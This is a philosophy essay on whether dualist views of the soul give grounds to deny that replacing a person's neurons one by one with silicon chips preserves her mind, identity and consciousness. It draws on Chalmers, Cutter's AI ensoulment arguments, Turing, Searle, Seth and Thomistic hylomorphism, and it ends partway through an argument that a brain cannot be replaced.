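# Dualist objections to the claim that a silicon brain preserves the mind

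## The silicon brain and the kinds of dualism

In the silicon replacement thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon parts that do the same work, and the person continues to talk and act as before. Functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact and not on their material, expect the replacement to preserve the mind. Many people suspect that it would not, and one old reason is dualism, the view that mind and body are fundamentally different kinds of thing. If thinking and feeling depend on a soul, then copying the brain's wiring may not be enough to preserve them.

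The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) reports a 2020 survey in which 22 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, compared with 51 percent for materialism, the view that the mind is ultimately physical. Dualists differ a good deal, and some do not object to the claim that a silicon brain preserves the mind.

### Replacing the neurons

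The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the case in steps in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), though Pylyshyn and Savitt had published similar cases in 1980. The surgeon first replaces a single neuron with a chip. Tiny transducers around the chip turn incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and the result is converted into the electrical and chemical output that the old neuron would have produced, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same input as before.

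Next the surgeon replaces the neuron beside it. Two adjacent chips don't need chemicals to communicate, so an ordinary digital link replaces the transducers between them. The patch of silicon grows, exchanging chemical signals only at its edges, until no neurons remain. If glial cells, the brain's other main class of cell, turn out to matter to the processing, the surgeon replaces them too. The body is unchanged, and transducers connect it to the new brain.

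The brain's functional organization survives all this. By that Chalmers means the abstract pattern of cause and effect among the brain's parts. A description of the pattern gives the number of components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the output of the whole depend on the input and on the earlier states of all the components. It doesn't specify what the components are. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization and are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition is needed because a sleeping twin might share the organization of someone awake but plainly doesn't share her experiences. The description also has to be fine-grained, because at a coarse enough level a brain is a two-part system, one part for each hemisphere, and many things could match that. Chalmers asks for a level fine enough to determine how the system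 would behave in any situation, and he thinks single neurons will probably do.

The dispute is over what would happen in the actual world. Chalmers grants that one can describe, without contradiction, a silicon isomorph that experiences nothing. He denies that this settles anything about nomological possibility, which is possibility under the actual laws of nature. One can also describe a world without relativity without contradiction, but that is no evidence against relativity in the actual world.

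### Three questions about the result

Suppose the patient, Vera, wakes up after the last replacement and complains of a headache, just as she would have with her old brain. We can then ask three questions. Does the silicon brain make her body behave as the old one did? Is anyone conscious, meaning that there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be the system on the operating table? And is the person who woke up Vera?

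People confuse these questions because in ordinary life their answers go together, but in this case they need not. The complaint might come out on cue while nobody feels a headache, or someone other than Vera might feel it. A dualist can describe a case in which Vera's soul departs and another soul joins the silicon, where the copied memory traces give it recollections of a childhood it never had. So the presence of someone conscious in that body does not show that it is Vera. And if Vera simply is her soul, she might go on existing somewhere while her body complains without her, so she has not necessarily ceased to exist if nobody in that body is conscious.

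### Functionalism and two dualisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains the functionalist view with a simplified account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature feel anxious, believe its body is harmed, and want the state to stop. Unless a stronger desire interferes, it also causes wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If something in a silicon-based Martian plays it, the Martian is in pain, and by the same reasoning so is Vera. Functionalism does not exclude souls, since a non-physical state could also play the role. But it has appealed mainly to materialists, many of whom think it overwhelmingly likely that only physical states do play such roles.

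Property dualism, as the Encyclopedia of Neuroscience's *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)* defines it, is the doctrine that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and irreducible to them, even if one thing, such as a brain, can have both. (Some philosophers give the same name to a much weaker claim, that no description in the language of physics can do the work of our psychological words. That is true of the word "hurricane" as well, and nobody is a dualist about hurricanes.)

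Property dualism gives no reason to deny that a silicon brain preserves the mind. Chalmers's 1996 book is one of its classic defences, and he thinks Vera would feel her headache. On his view, experience is something over and above the brain's organization, but a law of nature guarantees it wherever that organization occurs, whatever the material. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism and the law the principle of organizational invariance, and he argues for the law from the gradual replacement of neurons. Another property dualist could agree with him about what kind of thing experience is but hold that the law depends on biochemistry instead, in which case Vera's new brain would produce no experience.

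Substance dualists go further. They hold that every person has a soul, or on many versions is one, and that the soul has little in common with material objects but is in some way responsible for the person's mental life (Zimmerman 2005, *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two traditional meanings of "substance" here, a thing that can exist by itself and a unitary thing that persists through time. Plato and Descartes seem to have thought the soul was a substance in both senses, but a philosopher can accept one without the other.

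The difference between having a soul and being one matters to the question of what happened to Vera. Brian Cutter's *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* defines a soul in a way that covers both: an immaterial entity that is the basis of certain mental capacities, such as consciousness, thought or rational agency. On this definition, the soul itself may think, or the whole person may think by virtue of what the soul does, much as a person breathes by virtue of what the lungs do, although the lungs do not breathe. Ensoulment is the union of a soul with a physical system, and Cutter takes this to require direct causal connection in at least one direction. Directness rules out a union between a laptop and its owner's soul, because the laptop affects the soul only through the owner's body.

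### How soul and body might be related

According to interactionism, mind and body affect each other. A stubbed toe causes pain, and the pain makes the person hop about. According to epiphenomenalism, the stubbed toe still causes the pain, but the nervous system causes the hopping and the pain contributes nothing to it. According to hylomorphism, which goes back to Aristotle, the soul is the form, or organizing principle, of a living body. It relates to the body roughly as whatever enables an axe to cut relates to the axe.

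These views do not correspond neatly to the two kinds of dualism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind*, an epiphenomenalist may be either kind of dualist, depending on whether mental events, which on this view have no effects, are properties of the body or of some non-physical medium. Hylomorphism fits the list less well because it need not be a form of dualism. A hylomorphist may hold that a human being, like a plant, is a wholly physical compound of matter and form. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval philosopher who did most to develop the dualist version, thought the soul was immaterial and could exist without the body. Scholars still disagree over whether to count him as a substance dualist, partly because he described the soul as an incomplete substance.

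Interactionism, unlike epiphenomenalism, has implications for Vera's behaviour. If a soul affects which neurons fire, some events in the brain have no sufficient physical cause. That contradicts causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical one. (Some interactionists avoid the conflict by supposing that our actions have two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental.) A chip that reproduces what a neuron does under physical influences alone might fail to reproduce what the neuron does when a soul acts on it.

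### The soul-loss objection

Soul loss is the end of ensoulment during replacement, whatever the body goes on doing. The objection that it would occur, and would take the mind with it, has two premises:

1. A human mind requires a soul.
2. A brain whose neurons had all given way to silicon would not keep the soul.
3. Therefore the replaced brain has no mind.

The word "keep" makes premise 2 ambiguous. If the premise means only that Vera's own soul would leave, the conclusion does not follow, because another soul might have joined the silicon brain, which would then have a mind, though not Vera's. The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the silicon brain would have no soul at all.

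Read that way, the argument is valid, but it depends on premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1. Suppose that every mind needs a soul, and that a soul reliably unites with any physical system whose parts interact as a human brain's do and stays for as long as they continue to do so. Vera's brain meets that condition at each step of the surgery, so her soul stays. In this case premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. The story may be false of our world, but it contains no contradiction. Cutter gives the name "functional sufficiency" to one part of it, the conjecture that a human-like functional organization suffices for ensoulment, and argues that something like this conjecture deserves at least a middling degree of belief.

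Premise 2 needs a defence, though it can still seem not to, probably because silicon looks like mere matter. Substance dualists think neurons are mere matter too, and that any part they play in thinking depends on union with a soul. They therefore already accept that a soul can unite with mindless matter. The objection needs a reason why souls can unite with neurons but not with chips. Perhaps souls unite only with living things, but that is a claim about when matter can have a soul, and a person can believe in souls without holding any view on it.

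The same gap appears in each of the main dualist positions when one puts the three questions to them.

| View | Does it behave the same? | Is anyone conscious? | Is it the same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property dualism | Permits yes; undecided if experiences have physical effects | Permits yes or no, depending on which law links experience to matter | Undecided |
| Substance dualism with interaction | Permits yes or no; undecided whether a soul could act on chips | Yes only if the silicon has a soul; undecided whether it has | Permits yes or no; if a person is a soul, yes only if the same soul stays |
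| Substance dualism with epiphenomenalism | Yes, with or without a soul | Yes only if the silicon has a soul; undecided whether it has | Permits yes or no; if a person is a soul, yes only if the same soul stays |
| Hylomorphic dualism | Permits yes; undecided whether the movements are those of a living human being | Yes only if a human soul is the form of the silicon-brained body; undecided whether it could be | Undecided; depends on whether the same soul still forms the body |

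Only the epiphenomenalist gives an unqualified answer. On this view the soul never caused anything physical, so its absence would not affect behavior. No entry in the consciousness column is an unqualified no, so a dualist who wants to deny that a silicon brain would be conscious needs an argument beyond dualism itself.

### The objection without a soul

A materialist, too, can doubt that Vera has a headache, arguing that consciousness is a biological process that chips can't carry out. In conversation, people easily confuse this argument with the soul-loss objection.

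The philosopher John Searle is the usual example, though his position is milder than its reputation. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he argued that running a program is never enough for a mind. A perfect simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza, and he thought that a simulated brain likewise would not produce a mind. But he said he had not tried to show that only biological systems can think, an issue he called "up for grabs". He required an artificial brain to have causal powers at least equal to those by which real brains produce minds, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. His argument leaves Vera's case open. Her chips are hardware with causal powers of their own, so an argument against programs does not rule them out, but parts that match a neuron's inputs and outputs might still lack whatever power produces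 experience.

Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, held that neurobiological processes are the entire cause of consciousness, which leaves no role for souls. He accused his opponents of dualism in turn, because he thought that anyone who hopes to create a mind just by writing the right program must believe that the mind is independent of the brain.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, comes closer to rejecting the claim that a silicon brain preserves the mind. He makes a case that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. A living cell continually rebuilds its own material and maintains its own boundary, which a computer does not do. Seth also doubts that the surgeon could carry out the replacement. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up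 of damaging chemicals, so their signalling is hard to separate from their metabolism. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a messenger, passes freely through cell membranes, and silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. These are reasons to think that a silicon brain would work differently, and perhaps behave differently, from the one it replaced. But Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things.

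Different discoveries would answer Seth's objection and the dualist's. If engineers built silicon parts that maintained and regenerated themselves as cells do, Seth's main ground for doubt would weaken, but a dualist could still ask whether the silicon brain had a soul. Conversely, a dualist who thinks that souls accompany functional organization can accept a mind in a lifeless chip, which Seth's biological naturalism rules out. Hylomorphists are closer to Seth than other dualists are, because they hold that the soul is the form of a living body.

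## Does needing a soul mean that silicon has none?

Most substance dualists think that a living human body has a soul and a corpse does not, so they already believe that a body's physical state makes a difference to whether it has a soul. To work out what would happen to Vera, they have to say which physical states matter, and dualism alone doesn't settle that. Whether a body has a soul might depend on its being made of carbon, on its having grown from an embryo, or on the pattern of signals in its brain.

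### Descartes and the broken watch

In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649, in Jonathan Bennett's English version of 2010), Descartes argues that the soul leaves the body at death because the body's heat stops and its organs decay. He thought people reversed this order when they saw that corpses were cold and still and inferred that the soul had supplied the heat and movement until it left. He compared a living body to a watch that is wound up and running, and a dead body to the same watch when it has broken. Later in the book he adds that the soul relates to the whole assemblage of the body's organs. It does not shrink when the body loses a limb, but it separates from the body completely when the assemblage breaks up.

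Nothing like that seems to happen to Vera. Her heart keeps beating, her body stays warm, and her new brain does what the old one did. If her body is like a watch, the surgeon has replaced its wheels with others of the same shape without stopping it.

Descartes never considered such a case, and he gives only half of what a dualist needs here. He gives a condition under which a soul leaves a body, but he doesn't hold that every working body has a soul. He explained the breathing and walking that people do without willing it by the arrangement of their parts alone, as one would explain a watch. Still, someone who accepts his account of death can't simply assume that Vera's soul would leave. They would have to argue that replacing her neurons with silicon breaks the machinery of her body.

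### Turing's elephant

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered what he called the theological objection to thinking machines. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted no part of this, but he tried to answer it on its own terms. He thought the line between humans and animals looked arbitrary, because a typical animal differs more from a lifeless object than a human does from other animals. His main reply was that the objection limits God's power, since God could surely choose to give a soul to an elephant. We might expect God to do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a brain that could serve the soul's needs, but Turing thought the same was true of a machine. He argued that engineers who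 built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, and would instead be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

The appeal to omnipotence shows only that God could give souls to machines, which doesn't answer the objector's claim that he *has not*. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Selmer Bringsjord (2010) defends the theological objection and denies that Turing refuted it. But Turing's remark about the elephant's brain is useful even to someone who finds the rest of his reply too quick, because it shifts the dispute from what God can do to which bodies would suit a soul, a question the objector also has to answer. Turing himself didn't put much weight on any of this. He called it "mere speculation" and compared theological arguments about machines to the biblical verses that people once quoted against Copernicus.

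### What functional sufficiency claims

Cutter tries to say what the suitable circumstances are. Souls presumably don't appear at random, so he argues that if dualism is true, a soul reliably unites with whatever meets some particular physical condition. Being physically like a human embryo may be one such condition (or like a later fetus, for those who think the soul arrives late). If functional sufficiency is true, having a human-like functional organization is another. He leaves open exactly which likenesses matter, but his candidates include complex language, goal-directed behaviour, an ability to model the world and oneself, and a global workspace, which makes information from one part of a system available to the rest.

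Vera's case doesn't depend on how Cutter fills in the list. Her new brain is a functional isomorph of her old one down to single neurons, so she has whichever features count. Cutter's own subject is artificial intelligence. He thinks that if humans have souls, and someone eventually builds machines with human-level abilities and a brain-like organization, we should give at least a "middling" credence to the hypothesis that some such machines will have souls. If pressed for a number, he would put it above 0.25, but he thinks it shouldn't be very high because so much about the conditions for ensoulment is unsettled.

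Functional sufficiency is weaker than a soul version of Chalmers's organizational invariance. That principle would imply that any two functionally equivalent systems either both have souls or both lack them, even if they are quite unlike a human brain. Cutter takes no position on this stronger principle, and Vera doesn't need it.

### Aliens made of green goo

Imagine that we meet aliens who use language, make art and run a complicated economy. Their nervous systems process information in roughly the way ours do, but they consist of some green goo with no carbon in it. Cutter builds his alien-analogy argument on them:

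- A1. We should have at least a middling credence that such aliens have souls, assuming that we do.
- A2. If so, we should have a middling credence that a machine with a human-like functional organization would have a soul as well.

Few people will object to A1. The aliens do the things that we take as evidence of a mind in our neighbours, and it isn't obvious why a soul should require carbon. The argument therefore depends on A2, and anyone who rejects A2 must find a relevant difference between the aliens and the machine.

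Cutter accepts a proposed difference only if we can be reasonably confident that nothing can have a soul without it, that the machine lacks it, and that the aliens have it. Since humans have souls by assumption, humans and aliens must share the feature. It can't be their low-level material, because humans and aliens differ in that. It also can't be behaviour or functional organization, because the machine resembles us in both.

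The remaining possible differences between aliens and machines are mostly life, origin, and whether physical causes fully determine what they do. Cutter doubts that we can use life to conclude with confidence that machines lack souls, since a machine might count as alive and we have little reason to think that only living things have souls. He thinks that anyone who expects aliens and machines to differ in whether physical causes fully determine their behavior must already have a view about which of them has a soul.

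Cutter argues that artificial origin doesn't prevent a thing from having a soul. Suppose scientists assemble, molecule by molecule, something physically just like a human embryo. They place it in a womb, natural or artificial, and it grows into an adult. Very plausibly it would receive a soul, even though people made it on purpose. Some philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition would answer that a thing with a soul is never really an artefact, however it came about. Cutter replies that we then can't assume in advance that future machines will be artefacts either.

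He suspects that whether some matter has a soul now depends only on what is going on with that matter now, not on its past. A few philosophers hold the opposite view about consciousness. Michael Tye, Fred Dretske and William Lycan think that a creature's experience depends on what its brain states represent, which in turn depends on the creature's history. But they adopted this view to explain the mind in purely natural terms, which a substance dualist doesn't aim to do. It would also be odd for a cause to depend on the distant past. A particle swerves because of the conditions at the time, not because of something that happened centuries ago.

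The embryo case is a good objection to the unqualified claim that souls never join manufactured things. It is weaker against someone who thinks artificial origin matters only when the material is also unfamiliar, because the embryo is made of ordinary material. In any case, Vera was born and has an ordinary human past, and only her replacement parts came from a factory.

A more general weakness of the argument is that Cutter demands a single difference that we can be confident about, but an opponent might have several that she is unsure about. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to each of three claims: that only living things have souls, that only things with a natural origin do, and that only things whose behaviour physical causes leave partly open do. Suppose she also treats the claims as independent, and is certain that silicon would fail all three requirements and the aliens would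 meet them. The chance that all three claims are false is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and her credence that the silicon has a soul can't be higher than that. This is well below 0.25, though she isn't confident of any one difference. If she instead gives each claim a probability of 1/3, the limit is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.30, and she could agree with Cutter. So his test is stricter than his opponent has to accept. His argument makes it unreasonable to rule out a silicon soul on the ground of material alone, but a cautious dualist may doubt that it establishes a specific probability.

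Vera also has an advantage over the aliens and the machine because she had a soul before the operation, and keeping a soul may require less than getting one. Descartes held that a soul stays until the body breaks down, so a dualist who follows him could doubt that a machine built from scratch would ever acquire a soul and still expect Vera to keep hers.

### Bodies that suit a soul

Cutter describes three ways in which a human body suits a soul with powers like ours. States of the brain vary reliably with the surroundings, so the experiences they cause can give the soul a detailed picture of the world. A soul joined to a rock would have almost nothing to go on except the rock's temperature, which roughly follows that of the air around it. The human body can also do enough different things to express the subtleties of what the soul thinks and wants. Finally, the brain stores memories and holds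 information for short periods, which may help the soul to reason, much as a scratch pad helps someone to do a sum even though the marks on the pad are not themselves reasoning.

He calls a body that can cooperate with a soul in these ways "fit" to possess one, and this gives him his fitting-recipient argument:

- F1. Whenever a physical system is fit to possess a soul, a soul reliably unites with it.
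- F2. A machine that resembled a human being in functional organization and behaviour would be fit to possess a soul.

If both are true, such a machine would have a soul. Fitness comes in degrees, and Cutter sets the standard at the fitness of a typical living adult. Babies and people with brain damage who fall short of this standard may still have souls, because F1 gives only a sufficient condition for having one.

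The case for F2 is that all the listed ways a body can suit a soul depend on what the body does and how its parts interact. Silicon can also track the surroundings and store memories. Cutter's main doubt is about free choice. Engineers design digital computers so that chance events among their atoms don't affect their output, whereas some philosophers have suggested that the brain magnifies quantum chance into differences in behaviour. If free choice requires more than one physically open course of action, a soul could exercise it through a deterministic computer only by "doing violence to its physical structure". Cutter answers that the machine might still suit a soul whose rational agency is compatible with determinism, and that future hardware might not be deterministic. The doubt applies to Vera if her chips are ordinary digital ones, and it would weaken if the surgeon could build in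 as much chance as her neurons had.

F1 seems to me the weaker premise.

The rest of the argument also depends on F1. Cutter supports it by pointing out that fitness would explain why living human bodies have souls and why rocks and corpses don't. But rocks and corpses are evidence that a body *needs* to be fit to have a soul, and F1 is the claim that being fit is *enough*. People live in houses and not in quarries because houses are habitable, but that doesn't mean every habitable house is occupied. To test F1, we would need to examine bodies that are fit for a soul but differ from ours in other ways. The only fully fit bodies anyone has examined are human, alive, and the children of people with souls, and any of these facts might be the reason they have souls.

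A point that Cutter takes from the philosopher J. P. Moreland has the same limitation. Moreland observes that if a complex mind were joined to an object too simple to register its complexity, the complexity would be wasted. That is a reason not to put a soul in a rock, but it doesn't support putting one in every body that could use it, because no soul is wasted when a capable body lacks one. To conclude that a body fit for a soul actually has one, a dualist needs some idea of where souls come from.

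### Souls from God and souls from brains

Augustine, Aquinas and Descartes all held that God creates each soul. Cutter argues that there could still be a regularity that covers Vera's brain, even though God can do as he likes. Anyone who confidently expects the next human embryo to receive a soul already believes that God acts reliably in certain physical conditions, even if he remains free to make exceptions. This seems right, but it leaves open how far the reliability extends, because a long record of God giving souls to embryos is evidence about embryos. Whether he would also give souls to silicon brains, or leave existing souls in them, depends on his reasons, and believers have very different ideas about those. A body fit for thought is a reason to expect a soul if God wants there to be thinking creatures, but it may not be if he wants there to be human beings in particular.

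David Hershenov (2023), in *A Divine Alternative to Zimmerman's Emergent Dualism*, thinks that God's freedom is an advantage. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies. Nothing in the brain tissue explains why the soul should go with one half and not the other, but God could have chosen, perhaps because he did not want the person to die just then. Similarly, God might keep Vera's soul in place so that she can go on looking after her children, or he might equally decide that her time had come. God's choice could explain either outcome, so it gives us no reason to expect one over the other and can't support a confident prediction that her soul would leave.

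Other dualists think that brains produce souls. In *Against Emergent Dualism*, Brandon Rickabaugh (2018) describes William Hasker's emergent dualism as the view that a soul arises naturally from the structure and functioning of a living human brain and nervous system. On this view, the soul depends on them but is a new thing with powers of its own. Dean Zimmerman defends a similar view. On these accounts, a natural regularity links bodies and souls, so deciding whether silicon could have a soul doesn't require guessing God's plans.

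It is unclear whether the regularity would cover silicon. Hasker writes of structure and function, which suggests that a functional isomorph might be enough. But he also holds that the powers which emerge must already be implicit in the physical stuff, or their appearance would be magic. If that stuff is the particles found in all ordinary matter, silicon has them too. If it is something only living tissue has, Vera's new brain may produce no soul. Her old soul may not last either, since Hasker thinks the brain sustains the soul as well as generating it.

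Rickabaugh argues that emergent dualists have no good way to settle this. They say that a soul appears when matter reaches the right stage of complexity, but they can't specify the right stage except as the stage at which a soul appears. He presses two further problems:

- A brain has billions of overlapping parts, each only slightly smaller than the whole and each apparently complex enough to generate a soul. Surgeons have removed an entire hemisphere from some patients who then recovered normal cognitive function, so the whole brain isn't necessary. Why, then, does a brain not produce billions of souls? Zimmerman's answer is that the many patterns of activity all produce the same soul, each being sufficient for it. Rickabaugh replies that this may deal with the activities but not with the many overlapping parts of the brain.
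- If there is a minimum arrangement for producing a soul, then there is an arrangement that falls short of it by one particle. Adding that particle would bring a whole new thinking thing into existence, which is a great deal for one particle to do.

Only the complaint about the right stage matters for Vera, because without an independent description of that stage, nobody can check whether her silicon brain has reached it. The other two problems arise for neurons as much as for chips, so they give no reason to think that silicon is worse at producing souls. If they are fatal, they are a reason to think that brains don't produce souls, and a dualist who accepts them will probably turn to created souls instead.

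Even if God creates souls, a single particle may still determine whether a body has one. Hershenov denies this because God decides when a body receives a soul. But if God acts reliably on physical conditions, as Cutter supposes, he will give no soul to some arrangement and a soul to the next, differing by one particle. God might have a reason for drawing the line there, or might just have to draw it somewhere.

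### A nation of neurons

In a well-known argument against functionalism, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the job of a neuron, so that together they reproduce the functional organization of a human brain. Many people find it incredible that the nation would then have a mind in addition to the minds of its citizens. Functional sufficiency seems to imply that the nation would also have a soul.

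Cutter isn't convinced that this result is unacceptable. For those who are, he suggests adding the condition that no part of a system with a soul may itself have a soul. Hilary Putnam used a similar rule in his defence of functionalism to stop a swarm of conscious creatures from counting as conscious itself. Citizens have souls and chips presumably don't, so the rule would exclude a soul for the nation but not for Vera's brain.

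But the rule also has strange results. Suppose one of Vera's chips fails, and a technician with a radio does its job for an afternoon, sending exactly the signals the chip would have sent. If he counts as part of the system, the rule no longer gives her brain a soul while he is on duty, but does again when the new chip arrives, even though the signals are the same throughout. One could relax the rule to allow a single technician, but would then have to say how many are too many. Hershenov raises a related difficulty for emergent souls. Each half of a brain can support thought alone, so in an undivided brain each half must somehow stop the other from producing a second soul, and he finds it hard to see how.

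A dualist who thinks the nation would plainly have no soul therefore has some reason to doubt that functional organization is enough. How much this bears on Vera depends on why the nation seems to lack a soul. If the reason is that its parts are people, the objection doesn't apply to her chips. If the reason is that passing signals could never attract a soul, whatever passes them, the objection should also trouble anyone who believes that people have souls and that their neurons pass signals.

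### Catholic and other replies

In 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he denies that artificial intelligences have experiences or understand what they produce. Robert Long's newsletter essay *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts this position with that of Cutter, a philosopher at Notre Dame, a Catholic university. Long calls Cutter's view a kind of "soul functionalism". He doesn't share its metaphysics but finds Cutter's arguments persuasive, and he concludes that religious believers can be more open-minded about conscious machines than Leo is in the encyclical.

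The encyclical's reasons mostly don't apply to Vera. As Long quotes it, it says that AI systems have no body, do not mature through relationships, and do not know love or friendship from within. Vera has a body, and she grew up among people who loved her. The encyclical also says, more broadly, that no computational system, however sophisticated, can "create a heart that gives itself" or a conscience. But a dualist who thinks that God creates souls can agree that no machine creates one, and still wonder whether God might give a soul to a machine or leave one in a silicon brain.

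Edmund Lazzari (2025) defends a more demanding requirement in *Does AI Have a Soul?*, a lecture for the Thomistic Institute. Working from Aquinas, he argues that AI lacks genuine abstraction and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things) and doesn't meet the conditions for an immaterial intellect. The soul-loss objection needs this sort of argument because it gives a reason why a soul would be absent. But using it against Vera requires showing that she lost the power of abstraction when she lost her neurons. If abstraction is the work of an immaterial intellect, her neurons never did it, and the question is again whether the intellect would stay.

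### Acting on a middling credence

Cutter thinks that even his modest conclusion has large moral consequences. He argues that anyone who sees a moderate chance that a machine has a human-like soul should see a similar chance that it matters morally, and therefore takes a moral risk by treating it as a mere object. He compares this reasoning to arguments against abortion that rely on a moderate chance that the fetus is a person.

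Suppose that Vera needs a leg operation after the replacement, and a surgeon who believes in souls wonders whether to give her an anaesthetic. Assuming dualism is true, he puts the chance that anyone would feel the knife at one in four. Feeling the surgery would be so much worse than wasting a dose that even a one in a hundred chance would justify the anaesthetic. He should also allow for being wrong about dualism. If he gives substance dualism a probability of 0.6, and thinks there is an even chance that silicon brains are conscious if it is false, the overall chance that someone would feel the knife is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.35.

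Harder choices depend more on the exact credence that a patient with a silicon brain is a person. Suppose rescuers at a fire can save either one ordinary patient or three with silicon brains. A credence of 0.25 for each of the three gives an expected 0.75 of a person, and a credence of 0.4 gives 1.2. Some people will reject weighing lives this way, and Cutter doesn't offer a formula. He asks whether we may favour our own species as we favour our families, and whether we might owe more to ensouled machines because we made them, as parents owe more to their own children.

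Before the replacement, the same credence gives Vera an excellent reason to refuse the surgery, unless she is dying anyway. If she believes in souls and puts the chance that her silicon brain would have one at only 0.25, she should expect that most likely nobody would wake up. If she goes through with it, that 0.25 chance still gives everyone else an excellent reason to be kind to her.

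## The soul as the form of a living body

If the soul is the form of a living body, as hylomorphists hold, then having a soul is what makes a body alive. Chips aren't alive, so a dualist who accepts this view has a principled reason to think that Vera's soul might not stay. Until now, the soul-loss objection has lacked such a reason.

### Bread and corpses

A form, in Aristotle's sense, is whatever makes some matter the kind of thing it is. When Vera eats bread, some of its matter ends up in her muscles, and a hylomorphist would say that her soul has become the form of that matter. When she dies, her soul stops being the form of her body's matter. Aristotle said that a dead hand is a hand in name only, and by the same reasoning a corpse is a different kind of thing that only looks like a human being. So a hylomorphist doesn't need a separate theory of when souls leave, because if nothing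 on the operating table is a living human body, then nothing there has a human soul.

Plants and animals also have souls on this view, because they are alive. Aquinas thought that a human being has just one soul, which is responsible for both the healing of her cuts and her grasp of geometry. He also thought that no bodily organ does the understanding, so he believed the human soul could exist without a body, though he didn't think this was its natural condition. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, cites a passage in which he says that the soul joins the body so that it can exist and operate in a way that suits its nature. The soul needs the senses and the imagination, which have bodily organs, to give it something to think about.

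Cutter cites Edward Feser and J. P. Moreland as recent defenders of a broadly Aristotelian soul, though Moreland calls his own version only "Thomistic-like". He also points to David Oderberg, and to Moreland and Scott Rae, for an account of what an organism is. On this account, an organism is a whole that is more fundamental than its parts, and an internal principle belonging to its species directs how it acts and develops. A hand, for example, is a hand because of the body it belongs to. A computer would be a mere aggregate that its makers assembled from parts such as chips, which would still be chips outside it.

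### The hip, the heart and the visual cortex

Surgeons already put artificial parts into living people, and hylomorphists don't think this removes their souls. They distinguish parts that the organism takes into itself from things that are only attached to it. The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen, in *Brain Death and Irreplaceable Parts*, illustrates the distinction with hands. If a graft of a donor's hand succeeds, the patient's body integrates the living tissue into its own life, and the hand becomes her own. A limb made of plastic and metal never becomes her own in this way.

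If Vera has an artificial hip, it belongs with the plastic limb. Bone may grow tightly against the metal, but her body doesn't feed the metal or repair it. She has slightly less living body than before and an object lodged in it, and she is no closer to losing her soul. (The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Mature tooth enamel contains no cells and can't regrow, yet most people would call it part of the body. Perhaps it counts because the body made it, but Vera's body wouldn't have made a donor's hand either.)

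By the same standard, an artificial heart isn't part of Vera, though it is harder to dismiss as an attachment because she would die without it. Tollefsen accepts that a person can live with one, so an organism can depend for a vital function on something that isn't part of it. A hylomorphist who grants this can't object to the silicon brain merely because a lifeless device is doing a living organ's work.

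The hylomorphist can argue that a chip in the visual cortex differs from an artificial heart. Aquinas distinguished actions that pass into something else, such as heating or cutting, from actions that remain in whoever performs them, such as sensing and understanding. Pumping is of the first kind, so anything that moves the blood can do the heart's job. But seeing remains in the person who sees, so nothing else can do it for Vera. If the chip isn't part of her, it can't do any of her seeing. At most it can pass something on to the parts that are hers, as a pair of spectacles does.

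The patient might still see with the living cortex beyond the chip, if enough of it remains. If the surgeon replaces that cortex too, she has no organ left to see with, even if she goes on describing the view. She would still have her soul, as any blind person does.

A single neuron, though, looks a lot like a pump. It takes in signals from some neighbours and sends signals to others, and the chip that replaces it does the same. If this is all that each neuron contributes, it is hard to say what the chips fail to replace. The hylomorphist will reply that seeing is an act of the whole living organ, not the sum of the signals between its cells. That position is consistent, but it means that inspecting a single replacement would never reveal the loss.

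### Is the brain irreplaceable?

A part of an animal can be irreplaceable because nothing could substitute for it. Tollefsen thinks this is true of a person's sex cells, since children produced from someone else's cells would not be biologically hers, though losing her own wouldn't kill her. A part can also be irreplaceable in the sense that the animal can't live without it. The heart is an example, although a substitute for it is possible. Tollefsen argues that the brain is irreplaceable in both ways, so an animal cannot survive the loss of its brain. He thinks the soul is the only other part like this.

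His argument is about brain death, but it applies quite directly to Vera:

1. Suppose surgeons remove your brain and keep it alive in a vat. You would go with it, in a terribly mutilated state. If they later put it into a new body, you would be the one who woke up.
2. Suppose that the body left behind also stays alive. You are in the vat, so that body isn't you.
3. Now suppose that the surgeons destroy the brain instead of keeping it. The body left behind is exactly as it was in the previous case.
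4. Whether that body is you can't depend on what happened to some third thing. So it isn't you in this case either.

The rule in the last step comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that whether *a* and *b* are the same thing depends only on *a* and *b*.

This reasoning implies that if the surgeon replaces Vera's whole brain with a silicon one, the person who wakes up isn't Vera, however good the silicon brain is. Vera is wherever her old brain is, and destroying that brain wouldn't return her to her body.

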